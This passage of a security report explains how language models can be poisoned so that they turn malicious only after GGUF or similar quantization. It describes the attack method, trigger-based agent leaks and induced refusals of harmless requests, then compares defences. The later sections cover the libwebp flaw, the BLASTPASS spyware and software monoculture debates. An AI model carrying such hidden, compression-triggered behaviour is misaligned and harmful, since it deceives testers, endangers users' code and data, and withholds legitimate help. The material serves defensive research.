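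- **Refusing harmless requests.** The poisoned Gemma-2b refused 0.7% of requests at full precision and 39.1% with FP4.
- **Inserting a brand name.** The same base model, poisoned for this goal, mentioned McDonald's in 0.1% of answers at full precision and 74.7% with FP4.

The poisoned StarCoder looked safer than the original, which could attract the users who care most about security. Scores on general knowledge tests mostly changed by a few points. Safety training didn't prevent the attack. Phi-3-mini had received it and still mentioned the brand in up to 72.3% of answers after compression.

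Some models were easier to attack than others. A few very large weights increase a block's scale, which widens the range in which the block's other weights can move. Phi-2 has more large weights than StarCoder-1b, and its ranges were almost twice as wide. The gap in code security between the full-precision and compressed versions reached 80 percentage points for Phi-2 and 56 for StarCoder-1b.

### How Q4_K_M stores weights

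GGUF's most popular schemes belong to a family called k-quants, which use between 2 and 6 bits for each stored weight. Q4_K_M stores most of a model in a type called Q4_K, which divides each tensor into groups of 256 weights and each group into 8 blocks of 32. Modular's *block_Q4_K*, a page of programming documentation, lists what a group contains:

| Contents | Size |
|---|---|
| Two 16-bit numbers shared by the whole group | 4 bytes |
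| A 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum for each of the 8 blocks | 12 bytes |
| 256 weights at 4 bits each | 128 bytes |

The total is 144 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight. Q4_K_M averages more bits per weight because it stores some tensors in a more precise type. The M stands for medium, and the S (small) version stores fewer tensors that way.

To recover a weight, a program multiplies its 4-bit number, from 0 to 15, by the block's scale and adds the block's minimum. With a scale of 0.02 and a minimum of −0.15, for example, the block can represent values from −0.15 to 0.15 in steps of 0.02. The scale and minimum are also compressed, so the program first multiplies each by one of the group's two shared numbers.

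In the toy example, the largest weight alone sets the scale. With K-quants, the program chooses a scale that suits the whole block. For Q4_K, it starts from the gap between the block's largest and smallest weights and tries 21 slightly different scales. Each time, it rounds all 32 weights and calculates the scale and minimum that would give the smallest squared error, counting errors on larger weights more heavily. It keeps the best result.

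This seemed to make the attack harder. Changing any weight can alter the scale, and so how the other 31 weights round, so an attacker can't calculate a safe range for each weight separately. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) confirmed that the earlier method failed. When they used that method to poison a small Qwen model, the model mentioned McDonald's in 0.1% of answers both at full precision and in the k-quant type Q6_K.

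### The attack on GGUF

The 2025 attack no longer guarantees that every stored number stays the same. Each weight can move only towards the value it already has in the compressed model. If compression turns 0.12 into 0.10, the attacker can choose any value from 0.10 to 0.12. The attack also freezes the weights that most influence the scales: the largest and smallest in each block, and every weight in any block that determines the group's shared numbers. In Q4_K, about 76% of weights can still change.

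Moving every weight closer to its compressed value can still change that value. Suppose −1 and 1 are both compressed to 0, and the attacker moves them to −0.2 and 0.4. Both are closer to 0, but the single value that best fits the pair is now 0.1. To measure how often this happens, Egashira and colleagues changed weights at random within their permitted ranges. About 12% of Q4_K's compressed values changed, so most of the malicious model remained intact.

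They tested Llama 3.1 8B and two smaller Qwen2.5 models with nine k-quant schemes. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with an attack aimed only at Q4_K_M and another aimed at all nine schemes together:

| Measure | Original model | Poisoned, full precision | Poisoned, Q4_K_M | Q4_K_M, nine-scheme attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% | 36.1% |
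| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% | 23.4% |
| Answers mentioning McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% | 77.1% |

Compression alone doesn't cause these changes. When the researchers compressed an unmodified Qwen model to Q4_K_M, 82.7% of its code was free of detected vulnerabilities, compared with 79.8% before compression. The compressed model also almost never refused a request or mentioned the brand. The code figures come from test prompts designed around four kinds of Python vulnerability, so they don't measure how often a poisoned model would write insecure code in everyday work.

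A further experiment weakened the safety training of four small chat models. At full precision, they complied with at most 15% of harmful requests. When quantized to Q4_K_M, three complied with more than 90% and the fourth with 75%.

The 2024 attack relied on users compressing the model themselves. With GGUF, an honest converter could unknowingly spread the malicious version. The converter's digital signature would be valid, and repeating the conversion would produce the same malicious file. Since a few trusted accounts convert many of the most popular models, an attacker might only need to get one of them to convert a poisoned release.

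### Attacks on more schemes and on agents

Later attacks made the compressed model misbehave more often. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) keeps the sequence of poisoning and repair but changes the training method. In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) tested both this attack and the 2024 one on Gemma-2-2B. Averaged over three simple quantization schemes, the older attack inserted the brand name in 38% of answers and the newer one in 99%.

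*Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) reports a successful attack on more complicated schemes: GGUF's I-quants, which use sample text to decide how to round, and AWQ and GPTQ, which are outside the GGUF family. The attacker adds a few extremely large weights, which force the others in their blocks to round to zero. Adding a weight of 14 to the toy block, for example, would make the scale 2 and round the original four weights to 0. The attacker can therefore predict the damage without calculating a safe range for every weight.

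A poisoned base model may also affect models that other developers build on it. *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* reports that its attack survives when somebody else trains the model further.

Compression can also interfere with the attack. When Liu and Yan (2026) applied the 2024 method to agents in *AGENTQ*, the compressed models could no longer call tools properly. Liu and Yan then confined most of the changes to the early and middle layers. None of their six models misbehaved at full precision. After compression with whichever of three simple schemes worked best for the attack, the models carried out the attacker's action in 76% to 100% of tests containing a trigger phrase. In a simulated banking task, a compressed agent leaked an account value through an outgoing payment in every trial.

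That attack worked with AWQ but failed with GPTQ, which adjusts weights to compensate for errors in neighbouring weights. Liu and Yan did not test GGUF. Dardini and colleagues also found that success depended on the quantization scheme and the type of model, not just the number of bits. Their most successful attack made a compressed translation model swap friends and enemies in 85% of English–Ukrainian military messages. The messages were synthetic and followed templates, which may have made the swap easier to learn.

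### Adding noise or repairing the compressed model

The simplest defence is to change the weights slightly at random before compressing them. In the toy example, subtracting 0.02 from the second weight would turn 0.06 into 0.04, which rounds to 0 instead of 1. Enough changes like this produce a compressed model that differs from the one the attacker prepared.

In the 2024 tests, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of a compressed Phi-2 model's code that was secure from 18.5% to 97.5%, with almost no loss of ability. One tenth as much noise raised it to only 32.6%, while ten times as much ruined the model's ability to program. Noise also worked against the 2025 GGUF attack, but a standard deviation of 0.0001 was enough for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.001 made that model noticeably worse. A defender who doesn't know the hidden behaviour has no easy way to tell how much noise is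 enough.

*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes QVec, which aims to counteract the shift that compression causes in the weights. The paper reports that QVec removes the malicious behaviour without making the model less useful. When Seo and colleagues tested QVec on four models, it stopped most attacks but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 5 to 11 percentage points. They used the same strength for every model, which may explain part of the difference between the two results, but a defender who can't measure the attack would have to do something similar.

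Their own defence, ReQOR, runs 50 harmless prompts through the compressed model and compares what each part of it calculates with what the full-precision version would calculate from the same input. It then stores a correction for the largest differences. Against the attack that adds extreme weights, it did far better than the alternatives:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 68.2% |
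| Random noise | 58.7% |
| QVec | 65.6% |
| QuantGuard, which adjusts how weights round | 69.4% |
| ReQOR, small correction | 6.9% |
| ReQOR, full correction | 0.3% |

In the main tests, the small correction increased the average model size from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB. The full correction increased it to 4.90 GiB, which loses much of the benefit of compression. ReQOR also needs the full-precision weights, so it suits someone converting a model better than someone who downloads only a GGUF file. Seo and colleagues did not test ReQOR against an attacker who knows how it works and designs the model to avoid it.

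### Testing the version that people will run

These attacks depend on people testing only the full-precision model. Egashira and colleagues therefore recommended in 2024 that users test the compressed version before relying on it, and that hubs such as Hugging Face check how uploaded models behave after compression. Even a brief test would reveal the problem in a model that mentions McDonald's in 87% of its answers.

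Testing compressed models can uncover other hidden behaviour. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes a model designed to become malicious when a user trains it further. Compressing it to 4 bits, but not to 8, also activated this behaviour, so a tester could find it without further training.

Insecure code is harder to notice because it usually works, and behaviour that needs a trigger is harder still. In Liu and Yan's tool-selection tests, the compressed agents never used the attacker's tool unless the trigger was present. Inspecting the weights didn't help because their statistics were close to a clean model's. Liu and Yan recommend comparing responses to the same prompts at full precision and under each quantization scheme, while also searching for possible triggers. Clean models also change slightly when compressed, so a difference would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of an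 attack.

### No known attack outside the laboratory

Nobody has reported a model poisoned in this way outside laboratory experiments. Those experiments mostly used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Liu and Yan say they don't claim that any public model is poisoned.

This is weak evidence that none exists. Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face in November 2026 examined chat templates and looked for hidden programs, so it would have missed a GGUF file whose only fault was in its weights. But an attacker has easier options, such as poisoning a chat template, which requires no training. The quantization attack is most useful to someone who wants a model to pass public tests and reach users through people who convert it in good faith.

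### A predictable target is not a shared flaw

SentinelLABS warned about the dominance of Q4_K_M, which it found on 48% of exposed Ollama hosts. These attacks give that warning some support, because Q4_K_M is a good guess for an attacker who doesn't know how people will compress a model. For all three goals, targeting Q4_K_M alone also worked better than targeting nine schemes.

The advantage was modest, though. The nine-scheme attack still inserted the brand name in 77% of answers at Q4_K_M, and in 56% to 86% at the other 4-, 5- and 6-bit schemes. If users were spread evenly across those schemes, a single poisoned model could affect most of the people who downloaded it.

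The number of victims depends mainly on how many people adopt the poisoned model. Suppose 10,000 people download one and 48% of them choose Q4_K_M. An attack that works only with that scheme would reach 4,800 people, no matter how many others use Q4_K_M for different models. A clean Llama or Qwen file has no hidden behaviour for the attacker to activate, and publishing a poisoned model doesn't change the files already on people's computers.

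The memory leak in Ollama's quantization code was a flaw in shared code, so it put a server at risk whichever models its owner had chosen, and an update fixed it. Updating llama.cpp, however, can't remove malicious behaviour from a model that somebody has already compressed. Adding noise to llama.cpp's quantization tool could protect future conversions, but owners of a poisoned file would still have to find out about it and replace it.

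## The 2023 libwebp flaw and the argument about software monocultures

In September 2023, a flaw in libwebp, Google's free library for reading WebP images, put users of Chrome, Firefox and Apple's devices at risk at the same time. Many websites use WebP to keep pictures small, and many other programs also contain libwebp. The flaw, CVE-2023-4863, is a real case of a flaw in reading one format exposing most users, although the known attacks reached very few of them.

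### A check that came too late

The flaw was in the lossless version of WebP, which reproduces every pixel exactly. This version shrinks images with Huffman coding, which gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. In a mostly white picture, for example, white might take one bit and an unusual green twelve bits. The file stores only the length of each code, and libwebp uses those lengths to rebuild the codes as lookup tables.

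Google's developers had calculated in advance how much memory the largest tables would need. According to Isosceles' *The WebP 0day*, an analysis by the security researcher Ben Hawkes, their figures were right for every valid set of code lengths. But an invalid set could produce a larger table, and libwebp built the table before checking whether the set was valid. By the time it rejected the file, it had written past the end of the reserved memory.

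Most of the overflows in llama.cpp's GGUF reader came from arithmetic that wrapped round to a small number. The arithmetic in libwebp was correct, but the library checked the code lengths only after it had begun writing. The repaired version first goes through the code lengths once without writing anything, so that it can reject an invalid set.

Google had already fuzzed the lossless code extensively without finding the flaw. A file triggers it only if it has several valid tables of the largest possible size followed by a particular kind of invalid one, and a single wrong bit makes libwebp reject the file harmlessly. After the fix, Google released a fuzzer aimed specifically at the Huffman code, but Hawkes ran it for a while and it didn't find the flaw either. Hawkes suspects that whoever discovered the flaw found it by reading the code.

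### Spyware sent to iPhones

Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (2023) disclosed the attack on 7 September. Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates spyware, had examined the iPhone of an employee of a civil society organisation based in Washington. It found that an attacker was using a previously unknown flaw to install Pegasus, spyware made by NSO Group. The attacker sent an iMessage with a Wallet pass attached (the type of file used for boarding cards), and the phone processed the images inside it without the victim tapping anything.

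In *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, Google researcher Beer (2025) examined samples of the attack files and confirmed that they used the libwebp flaw. Crash logs show that attackers also targeted iPhones in November 2023, two months after Apple released a fix.

The attack seemed to work on only a narrow range of iOS versions. Beer didn't have a phone with the right combination of model and version, and could only make test phones crash.

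### Three CVE numbers for one flaw

Apple reported the flaw to the WebP project on 6 September and released its own fix the next day. It numbered the flaw CVE-2023-41064 and described it as a problem in ImageIO, the part of its software that opens images, without naming the image format. Google fixed Chrome on 11 September (Beer says the 12th) under the number CVE-2023-4863, which was recorded as a flaw in Chrome.

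Neither entry mentioned libwebp, so developers who used the library in other programs had no obvious reason to act. On 21 September, Hawkes could still only infer that the two numbers referred to the same flaw. A third entry, CVE-2023-5129, named libwebp, but NVD now lists it as a rejected duplicate. The record for Google's number was later corrected to include the library, as OSV's *CVE-2023-4863* (2023) shows.

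Hawkes took about three working days to reproduce the flaw with another researcher's help. Hawkes argues that withholding technical details mostly benefits attackers, because they are willing to do this work and few defenders have the resources for it.

The library was in many other products. Mozilla fixed the same flaw in Firefox 117.0.1, according to its *Out-of-bounds write in BuildHuffmanTable*. GitLab's *CVE-2023-4863* (2023) links to notices about the image programs ImageMagick, Magick.NET and Honeyview. OSV lists advisories from Linux distributions including Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and SUSE. Hawkes warned that attackers might be able to reach Signal and WhatsApp users on Android, which also supports WebP.

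### Days for browsers, years for bundled copies

Apple and Google sent updates to billions of users within days, but some small packages that included their own copy of libwebp took far longer. GCVE (2023) dates the fix for one Go package to April 2025, and Snyk's *Heap-based Buffer Overflow Affecting cwebp package, versions* (2023) lists no fix for a JavaScript package.

| Software | Fix | Time since Apple's report |
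|---|---|---|
| libwebp's public source code | 7 September 2023 | 1 day |
| iPhones and iPads | 7 September 2023 | 1 day |
| Chrome | 11 September 2023 | 5 days |
| Android | Not released by 21 September 2023 | Over 2 weeks |
| chai2010/webp (Go) | April 2025 | 19 months |
| cwebp (JavaScript) | None listed | |

The change to libwebp's public code was titled "Fix OOB write in BuildHuffmanTable", where "OOB" means out-of-bounds. Anyone watching the project therefore had four days to study the flaw before Chrome users got the update.

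### The 2003 argument, premise by premise

SentinelLABS' warning about a "brittle monoculture" of Ollama servers belongs to a debate that is more than twenty years old. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, argued that the dominance of Microsoft Windows was a danger to society. By one estimate they cited, Windows had more than 97% of the market. Their argument has six main steps:

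1. Power supply, food distribution, air traffic control and most other large services depend on networked computers.
2. Attackers can take over other people's computers and use them as weapons, so their power grows with the network. Geer and colleagues estimated that it was doubling every ten months.
3. An attack on ordinary computers threatens a whole society only if it cascades, with each infected machine infecting others. This is easiest when the machines are alike. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread quickly because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers".
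4. Spare computers don't help if they have the same flaw. Only different kinds of computer can limit the damage.
5. Many users won't install fixes in time. The fix for the flaw that Slammer used was six months old when the worm struck.
6. The market won't correct the problem, because people who need to exchange files with Microsoft users can't easily switch. Governments should therefore step in, for example by allowing no operating system more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry.

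They also argued that Windows was unusually flawed. They estimated that it had four to six times as much code as its competitors and, using the rule of thumb that flaws increase with the square of the amount of code, estimated that it had 15 to 35 times as many flaws.

The report's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had warned about Microsoft during the US antitrust case of the 1990s. The association said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Geer lost his job as a chief technology officer after the report came out, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

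The libwebp case supports the fourth and fifth steps. Using both Chrome and Firefox would not have protected anyone, and attackers were still trying to exploit the flaw on iPhones two months after the fix. But the attack did not spread from phone to phone, and a monopoly did not create the shared risk, since competing companies had all chosen the same free library. A 50% limit on any one browser would have left the same code in the others.

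Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, argues that popular software suffers more attacks because it is a more attractive target and because each attempt is more likely to reach a vulnerable machine. Both reasons apply to malicious files as well as worms.

### Objections to diversity

In a reply to Geer in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Aucsmith points out that diversity costs money because a company with several kinds of computer has to write its own applications for each. Aucsmith draws a comparison with an airline, which keeps to a few types of aircraft to save on maintenance, even though a design defect could ground the whole fleet.

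There may also be too few alternatives. Bradner (2004) calculated that any one flaw would threaten only about 10% of an organisation's machines if it used ten unrelated operating systems, but doubted that anyone could find more than three and called the monoculture argument "accurate but irrelevant". Schneier, who had helped write the 2003 report, agreed seven years later that two systems are little better than one. If both are equally flawed, users face twice as many flaws that each affect half as many people, so the average harm stays the same and only the worst case improves.

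In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) also argues that diversity can make a network weaker, because an attacker can target its least secure system. Rich (2010) makes a similar point about having more places to attack in *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity*. This objection to diversity is strong for a company, where one compromised laptop may give an attacker access to the rest, but much weaker for people who run models at home, since a flaw in one person's software doesn't usually endanger anyone else's.

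Another reply is that experts can audit and repair a shared component once for everybody, as they did with safetensors. The libwebp case only partly supports this. One fix worked for every product, and libwebp's developers wrote it within a day. But years of shared testing had missed the flaw, and developers still had to add the fix to each bundled copy.

### One system with random variations

In 2007, the US Air Force planned to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers and asked for a workshop on the risks. The workshop led to Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, by the Cornell computer scientist Fred Schneider (not the Schneier of the 2003 report). The report recommends that the Air Force go ahead, because attackers often exploit badly configured machines and experts can set up a single configuration carefully.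 However, it acknowledges that identical software makes programming flaws more dangerous.

The report's answer to those flaws is automated diversity, in which the computer randomly varies details of a program, such as the memory addresses where it is loaded, without changing what the program does. An attack prepared for one arrangement will then usually crash the program instead of taking control of it. This protection works only some of the time, and it doesn't help where a crash is itself a disaster.

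Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, conclude that the usual view of monocultures "oversimplifies and misleads", and that a monoculture with automated diversity is a sensible defence. Geer also welcomed automated diversity, telling eWeek that it was a "total vindication" when Microsoft announced it for Windows Vista in 2006. Geer later wrote in ACM Queue that there were advantages both to having all computers alike and to having them all different.

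### Whether diversity reduced harm

None of these works measures how much harm diversity prevented. Schneider's 2008 report says there was no principled way to measure diversity, so its recommendation rests on expert judgement.

One rough piece of evidence Schneier offers is the Storm worm, which infected 1 million to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. He attributes the low rate to differences in antivirus software, firewalls, settings and updates among computers with the same operating system. The figure can't show how much each contributed.

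The iPhone attack supports the same conclusion. It depended on the version of iOS, and Beer thinks the attackers probably used another part of the phone's software to find out how its memory was arranged. Small differences between copies of the same software evidently made the attack harder. But they didn't stop a well-funded attacker targeting a few people, and they are weak evidence about whether a second, separately written WebP reader would have helped.

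### Image files and model files

libwebp was in several of the most widely used browsers and operating systems. llama.cpp's GGUF reader is also in many programs, but Ollama has additional GGUF code of its own, and vLLM servers typically load safetensors. Nobody has counted the people who depend on llama.cpp's reader, but they are certainly far fewer than the billions who browse the web.

Browsers automatically display the images on a page, and iPhones automatically process images in messages, even from strangers. A language model normally loads only after someone has chosen and downloaded it. The main exceptions are servers that let other people choose the model, such as an Ollama server exposed to the internet.

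Images are also much easier to deliver than model files. NSO's customers needed only a way to send the victim an iMessage. The malicious image was 5.5 MB, while an 8-billion-parameter model at Q4_K_M is about 4.9 GB. A GGUF file could trigger a memory error without containing a full-size model, but a very small file might make a careful user suspicious.

Once a malicious file is open, model programs often offer less protection than iPhones do. iPhones process incoming messages in a sandbox called BlastDoor. Beer found that the attackers' code ran inside it, so they probably needed another exploit to control the rest of the phone, though two later crash logs suggest that there was also a route outside the sandbox. llama.cpp's developers leave users to set up their own sandbox. Ollama's standard Linux installation runs the program under a separate account, which can limit access to the owner's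 personal files but doesn't protect the prompts, source code and API keys that pass through Ollama.

### How updates reach Ollama and LM Studio

On macOS and Windows, Ollama installs automatic updates when the user clicks "Restart to update". On Windows, it can also install a pending update the next time it starts, so CERT Polska (2026) describes the process as silent.

Automatic updates can themselves be used to attack all of a program's users at once. Ollama's Windows updater, for example, didn't check signatures, and a second flaw let whoever controlled the update server choose where the file went on the user's disk. An attacker who took over Ollama's real update server could have sent malware to every Windows user who had left automatic updating on, even those who never opened an untrusted model. Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector,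 researchers say* reports that the setting is on by default and that the macOS version checks signatures properly.

Attacking a single user would have been harder than some warnings suggest. Hartmann (2026), in *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week*, names hotel and conference Wi-Fi as places where an attacker could interfere with an update, but the researcher who found the flaws says an attacker on the network would also need a forged security certificate.

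Ollama received the report on 27 January 2026 and added a fix to its public code on 11 May. The updater now accepts only installers signed by Ollama. Version 0.23.2, released four days before the fix, was still vulnerable.

LM Studio delivers llama.cpp in separate packs, so it can replace the GGUF reader without replacing the whole application. It began updating these packs automatically in early 2025 (LM Studio, 2025), though users can turn this off. LM Studio's *Changelog* (2026) for Bionic, a newer application from the same company, lists 13 llama.cpp packs in about two months of autumn 2026. A fix to llama.cpp could therefore reach users within days if the company included it promptly.

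These updaters don't always work. In February 2026, LM Studio (2026) fixed a bug that sometimes prevented automatic updates because the application failed to close first. The fix took effect only from the following update, so the old bug could still interfere with installing the update that contained the fix. In the autumn, the company fixed another bug that made Bionic reopen the old version on Macs instead of installing the new one.

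There are no public figures for how quickly private users install these updates. The available evidence comes from exposed Ollama servers. Malware Patrol's *Thousands of Ollama Servers Publicly Accessible* covers 4,400 of them, of which only about 7% had the latest stable release. Ollama often publishes several releases in a week, so a server can miss the latest one and still be fairly current. But about 38% ran one of four releases from the 0.5 series when version 0.9.0 was already available. The survey is undated, but its version numbers suggest it predates the public disclosure of the 2026 flaws.

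Programs with their own copy of llama.cpp may update much less often. localLLM, a package for the statistics language R, moved straight from an April 2026 build to one from October, taking in about 3,100 changes at once. The flaw in llama.cpp's RPC server that VulnCheck disclosed in November affects the newer build, b11869, but not the older one. The flaw would matter only if the package included that optional server and someone ran it.
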